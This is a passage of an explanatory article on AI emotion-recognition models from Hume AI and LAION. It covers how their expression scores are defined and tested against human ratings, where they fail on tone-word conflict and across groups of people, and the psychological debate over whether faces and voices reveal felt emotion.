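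Hume AI trained its first models on ratings of intensity, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Suppose six listeners rate the laugh's amusement at 50 out of 100 and the other four rate it at zero. The average is 30, the same as if three listeners gave it 100 and seven gave it zero. A model trained on averages gets the same target for a laugh that most people find mildly amused and one that a minority finds extremely amused. Hume AI's FAQ describes the scores both as the intensity of an expression and as the likelihood that someone would perceive the emotion.

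For a study of people's reactions to videos, Hume AI recruited 3,293 raters to watch the recorded reactions in two-second segments. The raters chose from 42 emotions, ticking every one they thought the person felt, without knowing what the person was watching. Their averaged answers measure perceived emotion rather than felt emotion, because they had only the recorded reaction to go on.

### Genuine and polite laughter

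Now suppose the woman laughs politely at her manager's joke, which she doesn't find funny. Ten people listen to this laugh too, and again six hear amusement, so both laughs have a target of 0.6.

If the encoder picked up a difference in her breathing that listeners miss, the model could use it to predict 0.8 for the genuine laugh and 0.4 for the polite one. These predictions would be closer to how amused she was, but the average loss for the two clips would rise from 0.67 to 0.77, so training would push the model to ignore the difference. Recruiting more raters wouldn't help if the wider population heard the two laughs alike, and neither would a larger network.

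If listeners hear a difference, the targets will differ and the model can learn to separate the laughs. Hume AI's current list of labels for speech includes "nervous laughter", which gives raters a way to describe one kind of laugh that doesn't express amusement. To separate laughs that listeners confuse, developers would need to get answers another way, such as by asking the people who laughed whether they had been amused. They could train the same encoder and output layer on those reports, and the score would then predict what people say they felt.

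Hume AI's newest models rely heavily on data from people who were performing. According to the October post on Releasebot, the emotion-labelled part of the company's speech data has more than 210,000 recordings and 270 hours of mostly performed speech, an average of under five seconds per recording. The face data includes more than 370,000 photographs of people copying a reference expression. More than 13,000 raters supplied over a million ratings of those photographs, or roughly three per photograph. Performed joy is good material for teaching a model what joy looks or sounds like to other people, but poor material for teaching it to tell performed joy from real joy.

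### LAION's open models

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open AI datasets, offers an alternative that developers can download and inspect. Its EmoNet collection, released with support from Intel in June 2025, includes face and speech models with 40 labels. Intel's *Do They See What We See?* (2025) describes how LAION used image generators to make the faces and an OpenAI speech model to produce the emotional speech. *EmoNet* (2025) explains that the voices are synthetic partly because privacy concerns make it hard to collect real recordings of people in sensitive emotional states.

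LAION also handles disagreement differently from Hume AI. For the speech benchmark, annotators with psychology degrees marked each emotion as absent, mild or intense. LAION kept a label only if three annotators independently gave the same answer, which produced a set of 4,692 clips. The woman's laugh would probably have been excluded. Even if annotators only had to say whether they heard amusement, and each had a 60% chance of saying yes, all three would agree just 28% of the time. The remaining labels are more dependable, but the benchmark has fewer of the ambiguous expressions that are common in conversation. Experts might also hear things differently from ordinary listeners. For the face benchmark, LAION kept more of the variation by having several experts rate each of 2,500 images from 0 to 7 on all 40 emotions.

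LAION also adapted Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, to describe emotional speech in sentences. LAION first tried to make Whisper produce a number for each emotion, but Whisper generates text piece by piece and its numbers were unstable. LAION then switched to captions built from templates, but Whisper overfitted to the repetitive wording. It worked better after a language model paraphrased the captions.

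Much of this caption model's training audio came from video blogs, online diaries and films. LAION labeled it with Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, so the labels were one model's estimates of emotion rather than listeners' votes. If Gemini tended to mistake tiredness for sadness, for example, the new model would learn to make the same mistake.

### Answering questions about a clip

An audio language model can also score emotions without a separate output for each label. An adapter converts the speech encoder's vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The model then processes the clip together with a written question and assigns a total, like z above, to each possible next word. Suppose the question is "Does she sound amused?", and "yes" gets 1.5 while "no" gets 0.3. If these are the only permitted answers, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or about 0.77.

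The developer could next ask the model about sarcasm without collecting new ratings. The answer would depend on what the model had learned about it from general training, and might rely more on the words than the voice. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, a post about a Hume AI benchmark, reports that such models sometimes appeared to infer emotion from cues in the text. A model that does this could score "I'm furious" as angry even when the speaker is obviously joking.

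Hume AI's Audio Decision API also answers developers' questions, but it returns probabilities without generating text. One published example asked how good a speech sample sounded. The model gave "bad" 63% and "poor" 29%. Of eight human listeners, six had chosen "bad" and two "poor". The model's percentages predict how a panel would vote, much like the 0.6 for the laugh.

Unlike the scores from separate outputs, the probabilities for a multiple-choice question have to add up to 100%. If a developer offers only "angry", "calm" and "happy", and the caller sounds embarrassed, the model has to divide the 100% among those three. Early experiments on facial expressions had the same problem when participants had to choose from a short list of emotions. Developers can reduce this problem by adding an answer such as "none of these".

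Developers can also supply context with the question, which may make the answer more accurate but means it no longer measures the sound alone. Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use* shows a caller saying "I've been on hold for twenty minutes", with an illustrative frustration score of 0.68. A listener who knows about the wait will probably hear more frustration in an ambiguous sigh than one who doesn't.

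### What developers receive

Hume AI's three services return different things. The figures for the second come from a copy of Hume AI's documentation dated 18 November 2026.

| Service | What the developer sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| First Expression Measurement API (closed June 2026) | Audio, images, video or text | 48 expression scores for each piece of speech, and another 48 for each face, usually between 0 and 1 |
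| Second Expression Measurement API (October 2026) | Audio or images, uploaded or live | Probabilities over 415 expression names and 190 voice attributes for speech, and 48 expressions and 27 visible descriptions for faces |
| Audio Decision API (November 2026) | Audio, a question and the possible answers | A probability for each answer, a rating on a scale, or the start and end times of a sound |

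The October announcement listed 414 speech expressions for the second API, made up of 23 broad emotions and 391 finer descriptions. By 1 December, Hume AI listed 413. In the November version, the API left out scores below a cutoff, so a developer who averages only the returned scores will overestimate how strongly people express an emotion.

### What a score claims

Hume AI defined its first API's scores by how an average person would label an expression, so a score of 0.6 for amusement means that about six in ten people would call the laugh amused after hearing it by itself. It does not mean there is a 60% chance that the woman was amused. The two numbers could match, but checking would require comparing the scores with people's own reports of what they felt.

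The first API's scores weren't strictly probabilities, because Hume AI said they could fall outside 0 to 1. The company does call the second API's scores probabilities. Its October announcement says they estimate how people are likely to perceive an expression, so they still aren't claims about feelings.

Hume AI researcher Brooks (2024), in *Can AI “detect” emotions?*, called emotion detection "an impossible form of mind-reading" and pointed out that people can smile while angry and laugh while sad.

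The company's marketing is less precise. Its listing for EVI 3 on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products, advertised a voice that "truly understands emotion". Hume AI's *Introducing the first audio-native decision model* includes the sample question "What emotion is the customer exhibiting?" In the launch post for the Audio Decision API, the company says that the product can identify whether a caller "is frustrated", but the sample question is only whether the customer sounds frustrated. Only the sample question matches the listeners' judgements that the model learned from, and a call-centre manager could easily miss the difference.

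Intel, one of LAION's partners, made a similar slip when it presented a chart as showing how closely EmoNet's face scores correlated with "actual emotions". According to its caption, the chart compares the scores with human annotations. The faces in that benchmark came from image generators, so there were no actual emotions to compare the scores with.

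## How closely the scores match human judgements

An expression score predicts what listeners would say about a recording, so researchers can check it by playing the recording to listeners. The result depends on the measure of agreement they use and on how much the listeners agree with one another.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually start by combining several people's answers into one. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) describes how this is done in MSP-Podcast, a large collection of natural speech from podcasts. A majority vote determines the label for named emotions such as anger. The target for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the speaker sounds) is the average of the annotators' ratings on a seven-point scale.

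Accuracy is the share of clips for which a model picks the same label as the majority of human raters. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the rest. Suppose listeners label 80 of a call centre's 100 recordings neutral and 20 frustrated. A program that labels every recording neutral is 80% accurate but never detects a frustrated caller.

That program does much worse on macro-F1, the measure that the organisers of a 2024 competition on MSP-Podcast used to rank entries, according to *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024). For each emotion, precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

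F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. The program gets 0.89 for neutral and 0 for frustrated, an average of 0.44.

Ratings on a scale need other measures. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the model puts the clips in the same order as people do, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Pearson's correlation, the ordinary kind, measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Neither changes if the model's scores are all too high. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) does:

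CCC = 2rσ_mσ_h / (σ_m² + σ_h² + (μ_m − μ_h)²)

Here r is Pearson's correlation, μ_m and μ_h are the averages of the model's scores and the human ratings, and σ_m and σ_h are their standard deviations, a measure of spread. Suppose a model rates every clip's valence 1.5 points too high but otherwise matches the listeners exactly, and both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The plain correlation is a perfect 1, but the CCC is 2/(1 + 1 + 2.25), or 0.47. If the model's average is right but its scores are only half as spread out as the listeners' ratings, the CCC is 0.8.

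A developer who compares one user's reactions to two answers can ignore a constant error in the scores, because subtracting one score from the other removes it. But if a call centre sends callers to a manager whenever their frustration score passes 0.7, the same error can change which callers are sent.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

Two people who hear the same sigh often rate it differently, and no model can match them both. Averaging more people's ratings gives a steadier target. If any two raters' scores correlate at r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of the average of k raters:

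R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For ten raters whose ratings correlate at 0.3, R is 3/3.7, or 0.81. This is the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of ten. A panel of three would have a reliability of 0.56.

A model that perfectly predicted the average rating of the whole population would correlate with the panel of ten at √0.81, or 0.90, because the panel's average still contains some sampling error. No model could be expected to do better. One more rater from the same population would correlate with the panel at only √(0.3 × 0.81), or about 0.49.

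When a company reports that its model agrees with a crowd better than one rater does, the model has passed 0.49 in this example but could still be far below 0.90. A model at 0.60 would beat the typical rater and roughly equal the average of two. It wouldn't need sharper hearing than a person to do this. A listener who hears impatience in everyone who talks fast will agree less with a crowd, but training a model on thousands of listeners averages out most such quirks.

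The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. A shared bias, such as seeing pride in anyone wearing sunglasses, raises R.

### Tests on voices

For a test on real speech, *VoiceNet* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) paired 3,944 clips with emotions from LAION's list of 40. For each of nearly 8,000 pairs, three psychology experts judged whether the emotion was present in the clip. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.086, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

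The researchers scored models by balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on pairs where the emotion was present and pairs where it was absent. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. Their best model, VoiceCLAP-Large, reached 0.702, and an individual expert, scored against the other two, reached 0.572.

This comparison favours the model, partly because its target was the majority verdict of all three experts, which is steadier than the verdict of two. The researchers also set its cut-off for each emotion using the same answers they then scored it on. With cut-offs from separate clips, its score fell to 0.682. Schuhmann and colleagues conclude that the model aligns well with the experts' consensus, but don't claim that it perceives emotion better than people do.

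An older classifier chose which emotion to ask the experts about in each clip. Even when it chose the emotion it ranked least likely, most of the experts heard that emotion in 38% of clips. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute this to errors in the classifier's ranking and the way emotions blend. The wording of the question may have contributed too, since a listener who is asked whether a voice sounds bitter can often find some bitterness in it. If so, a developer who asks raters "Does the customer sound frustrated?" will record more frustration than one who asks them to describe the customer's voice.

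An earlier test from the same group, *EmoNet-Voice* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025), compared models' scores with psychology graduates' ratings of 12,600 synthetic speech clips, including clips they disagreed about. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the graduates' ratings, practically the same as LAION's own two models. Hume AI's voice model had 0.274, but the test suited it badly. The model accepted at most five seconds of audio, half the length of the average clip, and returned no score for 39% of the samples.

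The raters' reliability in this test, measured by Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic, was 0.14. If that figure were accurate, no model's correlation with the raters' average could exceed √0.14, or about 0.37. Several models exceeded 0.37, so the 0.14 probably understates how much the raters agreed on what the models were predicting.

The results for single emotions matter more for training than the overall figure. Averaged over the models, the rank correlation was 0.62 for teasing and 0.54 for anger, but only 0.22 for interest, 0.15 for contentment and 0.12 for concentration. The pattern was similar on VoiceNet's real speech, where at least one model passed 0.5 for distress, impatience, anger and sadness, but none reached 0.3 for doubt or interest. The scores would therefore be less reliable for training a tutor on students' interest, or an assistant on users' quiet satisfaction, than for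 detecting anger, which users might well have put into words anyway.

People also struggle to agree on detailed descriptions of the voice itself. In a preliminary part of VoiceNet, people judged 57 attributes, such as breathiness and vocal tension, and their agreement did not reach even a modest standard for any of them. Hume AI's current product scores 190 attributes of this general kind. Better definitions might help raters agree, but for now a model could match one group's labels for "breathy" but not another's.

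Many clips of natural conversation also have no clear label, and tests often leave them out. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (2025) describes the Interspeech 2025 challenge, in which contestants predicted emotions in MSP-Podcast clips whose labels the organisers kept secret. At least five people annotated each clip. According to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (2025), the test set excluded clips where the annotators couldn't settle on one emotion.

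Both of these entries used the ambiguous clips for training, which is a sensible way to expose a model to unclear speech. But the test couldn't show whether this made the models better at handling such speech. Unlike the test, a voice assistant can't exclude ambiguous speech, so scores from the challenge are likely to overstate how well the models would do in conversation.

Hume AI uses another measure, the AUC. For sadness, this is the percentage of the time that the model gives a higher sadness score to a recording people labelled sad than to one they didn't. Chance is 50 and a perfect ranking is 100. In an October 2026 post on Releasebot, the company reported that its model had the highest AUC of 11 systems on more than 9,000 recordings from 32 public datasets. On the company's own ratings of finer emotions in 16 languages, though, the model was only comparable to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.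 The second result is more informative because Hume AI's long list of labels is meant to capture fine distinctions.

### Tests on faces

The experts who rated LAION's artificial faces for *EmoNet-Face* (2025) had an average pairwise agreement of 0.20, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. They agreed fairly well about elation and amusement but not at all about interest or concentration.

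LAION's face model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, and the small difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers correctly called this near-human performance, but an agreement of 0.20 is a low standard, and two experts who agree at that level could give very different scores for the same face. Hume AI's model of the time agreed with the experts only slightly.

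Hume AI later tested a new model on about 1,200 of those faces and reported a higher AUC than all 25 competitors. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 68, which means that it scored a face the experts had labelled with an emotion above one they hadn't about two-thirds of the time. Hume AI cites such results when it advertises its models as state of the art. LAION's researchers had also ranked their own models at or near the top. Each developer chose the measure and the competitors, so a customer would learn more from an independent test.

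### Audio quality is a separate test

In November 2026, Hume AI announced that its Audio Decision model reached 70.7% agreement with a panel's average judgement, compared with 56.5% for individual raters. The figures come from the company's own initial evaluation, and the announcement on Releasebot doesn't describe the recordings, the questions or the size of the panel. The model can answer questions about sirens and accents as well as feelings, so the 70.7% may mostly measure agreement on things other than emotion.

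Eleven days later, Hume AI published much more detail about a different set of tests. All of its comparisons with individual raters concerned the quality or appeal of audio. For example, when people compared pairs of synthetic voices for naturalness, the model picked the majority's choice 68.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a single rater. The model beat a single rater in six of seven comparisons. It did much worse at judging how complex a recording's production was, with a correlation of 0.435 compared with the rater's 0.738.

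The company also calculated how many raters it would take to match the model. For NISQA, a set of recordings rated for sound quality, it would take about two. By the reasoning above, the model is a good replacement for one listener but a poor one for a panel of ten.

The model's probabilities were well calibrated on the company's internal test, where the crowd agreed 74% of the time when the model was 75% confident. On the synthetic voices, the typical gap between confidence and agreement was 11 percentage points. These results would help a developer choose between two artificial voices. The developer couldn't use them to tell whether the model would recognise disappointment in a tenant's sigh, because noticing that a recording is crackly is a different skill from noticing that a person is let down.

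### Performed speech, new datasets and noise

Researchers have tested many emotion models on recordings of actors, who tend to exaggerate. In some collections, the words also reveal the emotion. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-audio identified the emotion in one such collection, eNTERFACE'05, with up to 91% accuracy. The model chose from six emotions, and the sentences were written to express them, so this result is a poor guide to how well it would identify the emotion of a customer who says "okay" in a flat voice.

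Models also tend to lose accuracy on datasets they weren't built for. Each dataset has its own microphones, speakers and labelling rules, and a model can learn those along with the emotions. Emmanouilidou and Gamper (2025), in *Exploring cross-dataset generalization of Speech Emotion Recognition models*, call this a critical challenge holding back adoption of the technology. They have tried training a model on several datasets together so that it learns what anger sounds like in all of them.

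VoiceCLAP-Large is a useful test of that remedy because its developers trained it on nine collections of speech and then applied it to others without further training. It picked the right emotion 51% of the time on CREMA-D, which has six emotions, and 32% of the time on IEMOCAP, which has nine, both better than guessing. The model it was adapted from scored only 21% on CREMA-D, so the extra training helped there.

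On RAVDESS, a set of actors' recordings with eight emotions, accuracy fell from 32% to 30%, while macro-F1 rose from 0.285 to 0.330. The adapted model evidently did better on some emotions that the earlier model had handled poorly. Which model a developer should prefer depends on the emotions the product needs to recognise, and a single score would hide that trade-off.

Background noise can change both the sound of a voice and the words that a model transcribes. A Hugging Face post about Hume AI's own voice benchmark includes one example in which transcription errors were about four times as frequent over noise as over music. An emotion model that depends on the transcript will have those errors in its input.

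Researchers can measure how noise alone affects emotion scores by adding it to clips that already have labels. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) describes such a test at two noise levels. The speech is about 32 times as powerful as the noise at the milder level and about three times as powerful at the harsher one. A developer whose customers call from the street should run something like the harsher test before relying on any published score. Hume AI similarly advises teams that use its judgements for training to check them against representative human ratings.

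### Words against tone

Many models that appear to detect emotion in a voice rely largely on the words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of the words from that of the voice with a benchmark called LISTEN. Some clips have neutral words in an emotional voice, such as "It's eleven o'clock" said angrily. In others, the tone matches the words or conflicts with them, as in sarcasm. The rest contain only laughs, sighs and similar sounds. For each clip, the models chose an emotion from a list.

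| What the clip contained | Best model's accuracy from audio alone | Accuracy of always choosing the most common emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional tone | 34.9% | 16.9% |
| Matching words and tone | 42.4% | 26.5% |
| Conflicting words and tone | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| Sounds without words | 22.7% | 32.6% |

The models got some information from tone, since they did better than guessing when the words were neutral. But on sarcasm, the best model did no better than a program that always gave the same answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 42.6% when it also had a transcript, only slightly better than that program.

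Chen and colleagues also calculated how well each model would do if it kept its favourite answers but assigned them to clips at random:

expected accuracy = Σ p_i q_i

Here p_i is how often the model gives emotion i, and q_i is how often that emotion is correct. On the conflicting clips, Gemini would have scored 22.5% this way, but it scored 36.9% from audio alone. So it did pick up some emotional information from the recordings, although always choosing the most common emotion would have scored higher.

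The result for laughs and sighs is the most troubling for expression-based training, because those are the reactions that Hume AI suggests developers count. People might also struggle to name the emotion in an isolated sigh, so some of these errors may be due to the difficulty of the task. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a system with a separate detector for vocal bursts might do better. But a general audio model that can describe a conversation may not be able to interpret a sigh.

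Giving a model more information sometimes made it less accurate. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy in judging emotional speech with neutral words fell from 34.0% with audio alone to 19.8% when it also received the transcript. The neutral words apparently biased it towards answering "neutral".

More recent tests find the same pattern, though its strength varies by model. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested three models on the same sentences spoken in seven styles. One, Chroma, labelled "Go to hell!" angry in every style, even when the speaker was laughing, and labelled a weather forecast neutral in every style. It identified the tone correctly in 22.6% of cases, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Qwen2.5-Omni reached 53.7%, which shows that an audio language model can use tone. But it too gave the same answer for all seven styles when the speaker said "I am really, really happy".

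Jing and Laban looked for conflict between words and voice in existing recordings instead of staging it. For each clip, they estimated the valence, arousal and dominance of the words from a dictionary of rated words, and those of the voice with a speech model. They used the distance between the two sets of estimates as a measure of conflict, and it correlated at 0.65 with people's judgements of mismatch. The clips came from scripted speech, the television series *Friends* and online opinion videos. In all three, an audio model was more likely to name the wrong emotion when the conflict was greater, even after the researchers allowed for some emotions being harder to recognise than others.

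Jing and Laban also tried a prompt that told the models how to resolve conflicts between words and voice. With this prompt, conflict still predicted GPT-audio's errors on the scripted speech. Conventional classifiers trained on the numbers extracted from words and voice didn't have this problem, and if anything did better on conflicting clips. This suggests that the recordings contain the necessary information and that language models combine it badly, but the two kinds of model differ in too many ways for the comparison to show the cause.

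Specialised speech models can lose accuracy when a speaker's tone conflicts with the words. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) tested eight approaches, including a model designed for emotion, on a new set of clips with this conflict. In one, a soldier about to leave on a suicide mission records loving words for his parents in a voice shaking with fear. The established methods were less accurate on these clips, although most had done well on older datasets, presumably in part by relying on the words.

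This kind of error would matter a great deal in training because polite users say "that's great, thanks" to answers they dislike, and a score based on their words would rate them as pleased. The developer could get the same information more easily from a transcript.

### Differences between groups of people

A model can agree well with human judgements on average and still work badly for some people. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services. Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players who smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's service scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous.

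Those services are too old to be evidence of how current products behave, but the study's design is still useful. Rank correlation within each group could have missed the problem completely, because a model that adds 0.2 to every Black player's anger score can still rank the players within each group correctly. Detecting the error requires comparing the groups while holding the expression constant.

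Expression is hard to hold constant in ordinary photographs, because two people who smile equally may differ around the eyes. Artificial faces offer more control. The prompts for EmoNet-Face covered 14 ethnic backgrounds and ages from 20 to 80, with 45% men, 45% women and 10% non-binary people. This makes the test set more varied than one built from typical web photographs. But the main comparison pools all the faces, so it can't show whether a model is worse at reading, say, older women. The image generator may also reproduce stereotypes about how an angry woman looks, and these would end up in the test.

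Voices vary by age, accent and language as well as gender. MSP-Podcast is in English. EmoNet-Voice covers four languages but has only 11 synthetic voices, which Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge don't represent the full range of accents, dialects and ages. Hume AI found that its model is comparable to Gemini across 16 languages, but both could still be worse in Bengali than in English.

Comparing a model's scores with human ratings can't reveal mistakes that the model and the raters share. For example, Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face and flatten the voice. If raters see no amusement in the face of an amused person with Parkinson's, and the model gives a low amusement score, the model and the raters agree but are both wrong. The same can happen when raters who aren't autistic misread an autistic person's expression. To find such mistakes, researchers would have to ask the people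 in the recordings what they felt.

One partial remedy is to balance the training data. The VoiceCLAP researchers sorted a huge speech collection into 3,000 clusters of similar voices, then sampled across the clusters and the 40 emotions. They report that this reduced the collection's skew towards some emotions but didn't remove it. Another partial remedy is to train on strangers' imitations of each expression, as Hume AI's researchers did to reduce the influence of appearance. That doesn't help people whose faces can't easily make the expression.

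A developer can also compare each user's scores only with that user's other scores. If a model always scores the sadness in an older woman's voice 0.2 too high, subtracting her score for one answer from her score for another removes the error. This wouldn't be enough for a man with Parkinson's whose scores move by only 0.1 when other people's move by 0.5. If the developer adds up everyone's scores, five users like him count only as much as one of the others, and the assistant learns mainly to please people with expressive faces.

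Dividing each user's scores by that user's usual range would restore his influence, but it would also multiply the random errors in his scores by five. The developer would probably learn more by asking him whether the answer had helped.

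## Whether expressions show what people feel

Psychologists usually test whether expressions reveal emotions by asking people what they felt. They might film someone watching a sad scene, then compare her expression with her account of how she felt. If the two disagree, either her expression or her account was misleading, and the psychologists would need a third measure to tell which.

### Self-report as the yardstick

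Instruments can record heart rate, sweating and brain activity without relying on anyone's opinion, but *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers haven't found a pattern in these measurements that identifies the same emotion from study to study. For example, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and it rises in other emotions too.

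Researchers sometimes assume that a situation causes a particular emotion. In a 1983 experiment, one team gave babies a cookie, took it away, and treated the scowls that followed as anger. The same team later concluded that these facial movements went with distress in general.

Researchers can ask adults what they feel, so they usually use self-reports as the standard for judging expressions. But people can have an emotion without noticing it, and those with alexithymia struggle to put their feelings into words. Asking during an experience interrupts it, and asking afterwards relies on memory. Barrett and her co-authors therefore object when researchers call a match between faces and self-reports "accuracy". They consider it only agreement between human judgements, any of which could be wrong.

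Random mistakes in either the reports or the facial measurements make the link between them look weaker than it is. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_face × R_report)

where the two Rs are the reliabilities of the measurements. If feelings and faces really correlated at 0.5, and the reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.6, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.35. People who believe that faces are informative can fairly say that low correlations are partly due to poor measurement. But some mistakes have the opposite effect. A guest who smiles through a dull dinner out of politeness may also say that she enjoyed it out of politeness, and then her face and her report agree although neither reflects what she felt.

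### How often the expected face appears

*The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) reports that the developers of several face-reading tools took for granted that facial expressions match feelings. An app that detects a scowl and reports anger depends on this assumption. Its users need to know P(anger | scowl), the probability that a scowling person is angry, but most experiments measure P(scowl | anger), the probability that an angry person scowls.

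Barrett and colleagues set out four tests that a scowl would have to pass to count as an expression of anger. The first is reliability, which here means that people usually scowl when they are angry, although the word more often refers to the consistency of a measurement. The second is specificity, which means that people rarely scowl when they aren't angry. The third is that both findings generalise beyond the laboratory and across cultures. The fourth is validity, which requires good grounds for believing that the people in the experiments really were angry, and studies almost never address it.

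For the first test, Barrett and her co-authors adapted thresholds that Keltner, later a collaborator of Cowen's, had helped to set. They counted 20–39% as weak, 40–69% as moderate and 70% or more as strong. In a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) of 47 studies and 3,599 people, participants made the expected face in only 19% of emotional episodes on average, which is below even the weak range. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. She added that they might instead cry, smile or gasp, and that people also scowl when concentrating.

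The evidence on specificity is thinner because most studies don't report how often people make a face without having the emotion. But people can fake the Duchenne smile, which crinkles the corners of the eyes and which psychologists long treated as a sign of genuine happiness. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes an experiment in which people smiled during a frustrating task as well as a delightful one. A developer who rewarded an assistant for users' smiles could end up rewarding it for frustrating them.

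To judge whether expressions generalise across cultures, Barrett and her co-authors looked for studies that measured people's spontaneous facial movements during emotions in small, remote societies, and found none. The nearest evidence came from Ekman's work with the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who heard short stories and showed how their faces would look in them. American students watched videos of nine Fore participants and chose from six emotions. They identified happiness 73% of the time but fear only 18%. The Fore participants were posing, though, and people tend to make the expected faces more reliably when asked to than when they feel the emotion.

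*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) reports three further meta-analyses of the same six emotions. The first included only studies that used the Facial Action Coding System and required the complete expected expression. Emotion and expression occurred together at an average rate of 0.13. The second also accepted partial expressions, and the rate rose to 0.23. The third measured the correlation between how strongly people reported feeling an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it, which averaged 0.30. The link between emotion and expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

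In a small experiment, researchers showed people the scene from *The Shining* in which Jack Nicholson attacks a bathroom door with an axe. None of the 11 viewers who reported only surprise made the standard surprised face. Of the 14 who reported only disgust, one made the expected face. Both viewers who reported only fear made the expected face, but two people are too few to conclude much from.

### Actors with a scene to play

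Ordinary people may be bad at showing their feelings, or may hide them from researchers, so Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied professional actors in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*. They took 604 photographs from two books in which actors respond to detailed scenes, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. Without seeing the photographs, 839 people read the scenes and rated how strongly each would evoke each of 13 emotions. Three experts coded the actors' facial movements.

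To compare an actor's face with the expected one, the researchers calculated

m = 2 × (number of action units in both faces) / (total number of action units across the two faces)

An actor who used four action units would score 4/7, or 0.57, if two of them were among the three in the expected face. The median score was below 0.4 for most emotions, 0.44 to 0.50 for fear, happiness and surprise, and 0.63 for awe, though only two scenes evoked awe. The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenes, which Le Mau and colleagues say matches the rate in Barrett's review, and about half of their scowls came in scenes that evoked other emotions.

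The study also tested how much the scene affects what people see in a face. Two more groups rated the photographs, one with the scenes and one without. Ratings of a face together with its scene had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scene alone, and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. Viewers used both but relied more on the scene, except for anger, where the face mattered at least as much.

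This is good evidence that skilled people portray the same emotion in many ways, but it isn't direct evidence about felt emotion. The actors may not have felt anything, and the researchers classified each scene by the emotion readers thought it would evoke. Photographs also leave out movement. The actors were posing for a book too, which gave them a reason to vary their expressions.

### The case for richer expressions

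The comment *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) accepts Durán and Fernández-Dols's calculations but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that the association is large by the standards of psychology, at up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality research. It also criticises Durán and Fernández-Dols for excluding some studies, such as those that followed the same person across several emotions, and for leaving studies of amusement out of the main analysis of happiness.

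Both readings of the numbers can be right. A correlation of 0.30 is strong evidence that feelings and facial expressions are connected. But it leaves 91% of the variation in one unexplained by the other, so it is far too weak for an app to tell an individual user what she is feeling.

The complaint about excluded studies matters more in practice. If one person smiles at everything and another hardly ever smiles, comparing them will hide how closely each one's smiles follow her own feelings. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis matches, compared feelings and expressions within each player. The intensity of players' feelings correlated with the intensity of their expressions at 0.58 after points they won and 0.64 after points they lost, about twice the average in the meta-analysis. After a won point, each one-unit increase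 in the intensity of a player's feeling nearly doubled the odds that both outside coders would see a positive expression. However, tennis players have intense feelings and usually little reason to hide them, whereas someone asking an assistant about a parking fine may feel less strongly and have more reason to hide it.

Cowen, Keltner and their colleagues object to the use of six expected faces. In *Mapping the Passions* (Cowen, Sauter and colleagues, 2019), they argued that the long dispute about what expressions can reveal had concentrated on six emotions and one standard face for each. If an angry woman presses her lips together, looks away and answers a second late, a test based on those faces counts her as evidence that faces don't show emotion, because she hasn't scowled. But someone who saw her movements unfold, heard her voice and knew what had just happened might have no doubt that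 she was angry. If so, the low figures show that the six standard faces are a poor guide to emotion, but they don't show how much information a person's whole behaviour contains.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Keltner wrote in 2017 that no set of facial movements or vocal cues corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. Barrett and her co-authors said that facial movements carry information whose meaning depends on context. They limited their review to six emotions because there was little research on others. A search of the psychological literature for facial expressions of those six found over 700 entries, while a search for love, shame, contempt, hate, interest, distress and guilt found fewer than 70. Barrett's group was right that there was little evidence for a richer account in 2019. Advocates of that account still had to show that their longer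 list of expressions could predict what people reported feeling.

### Forty-five thousand filmed reactions

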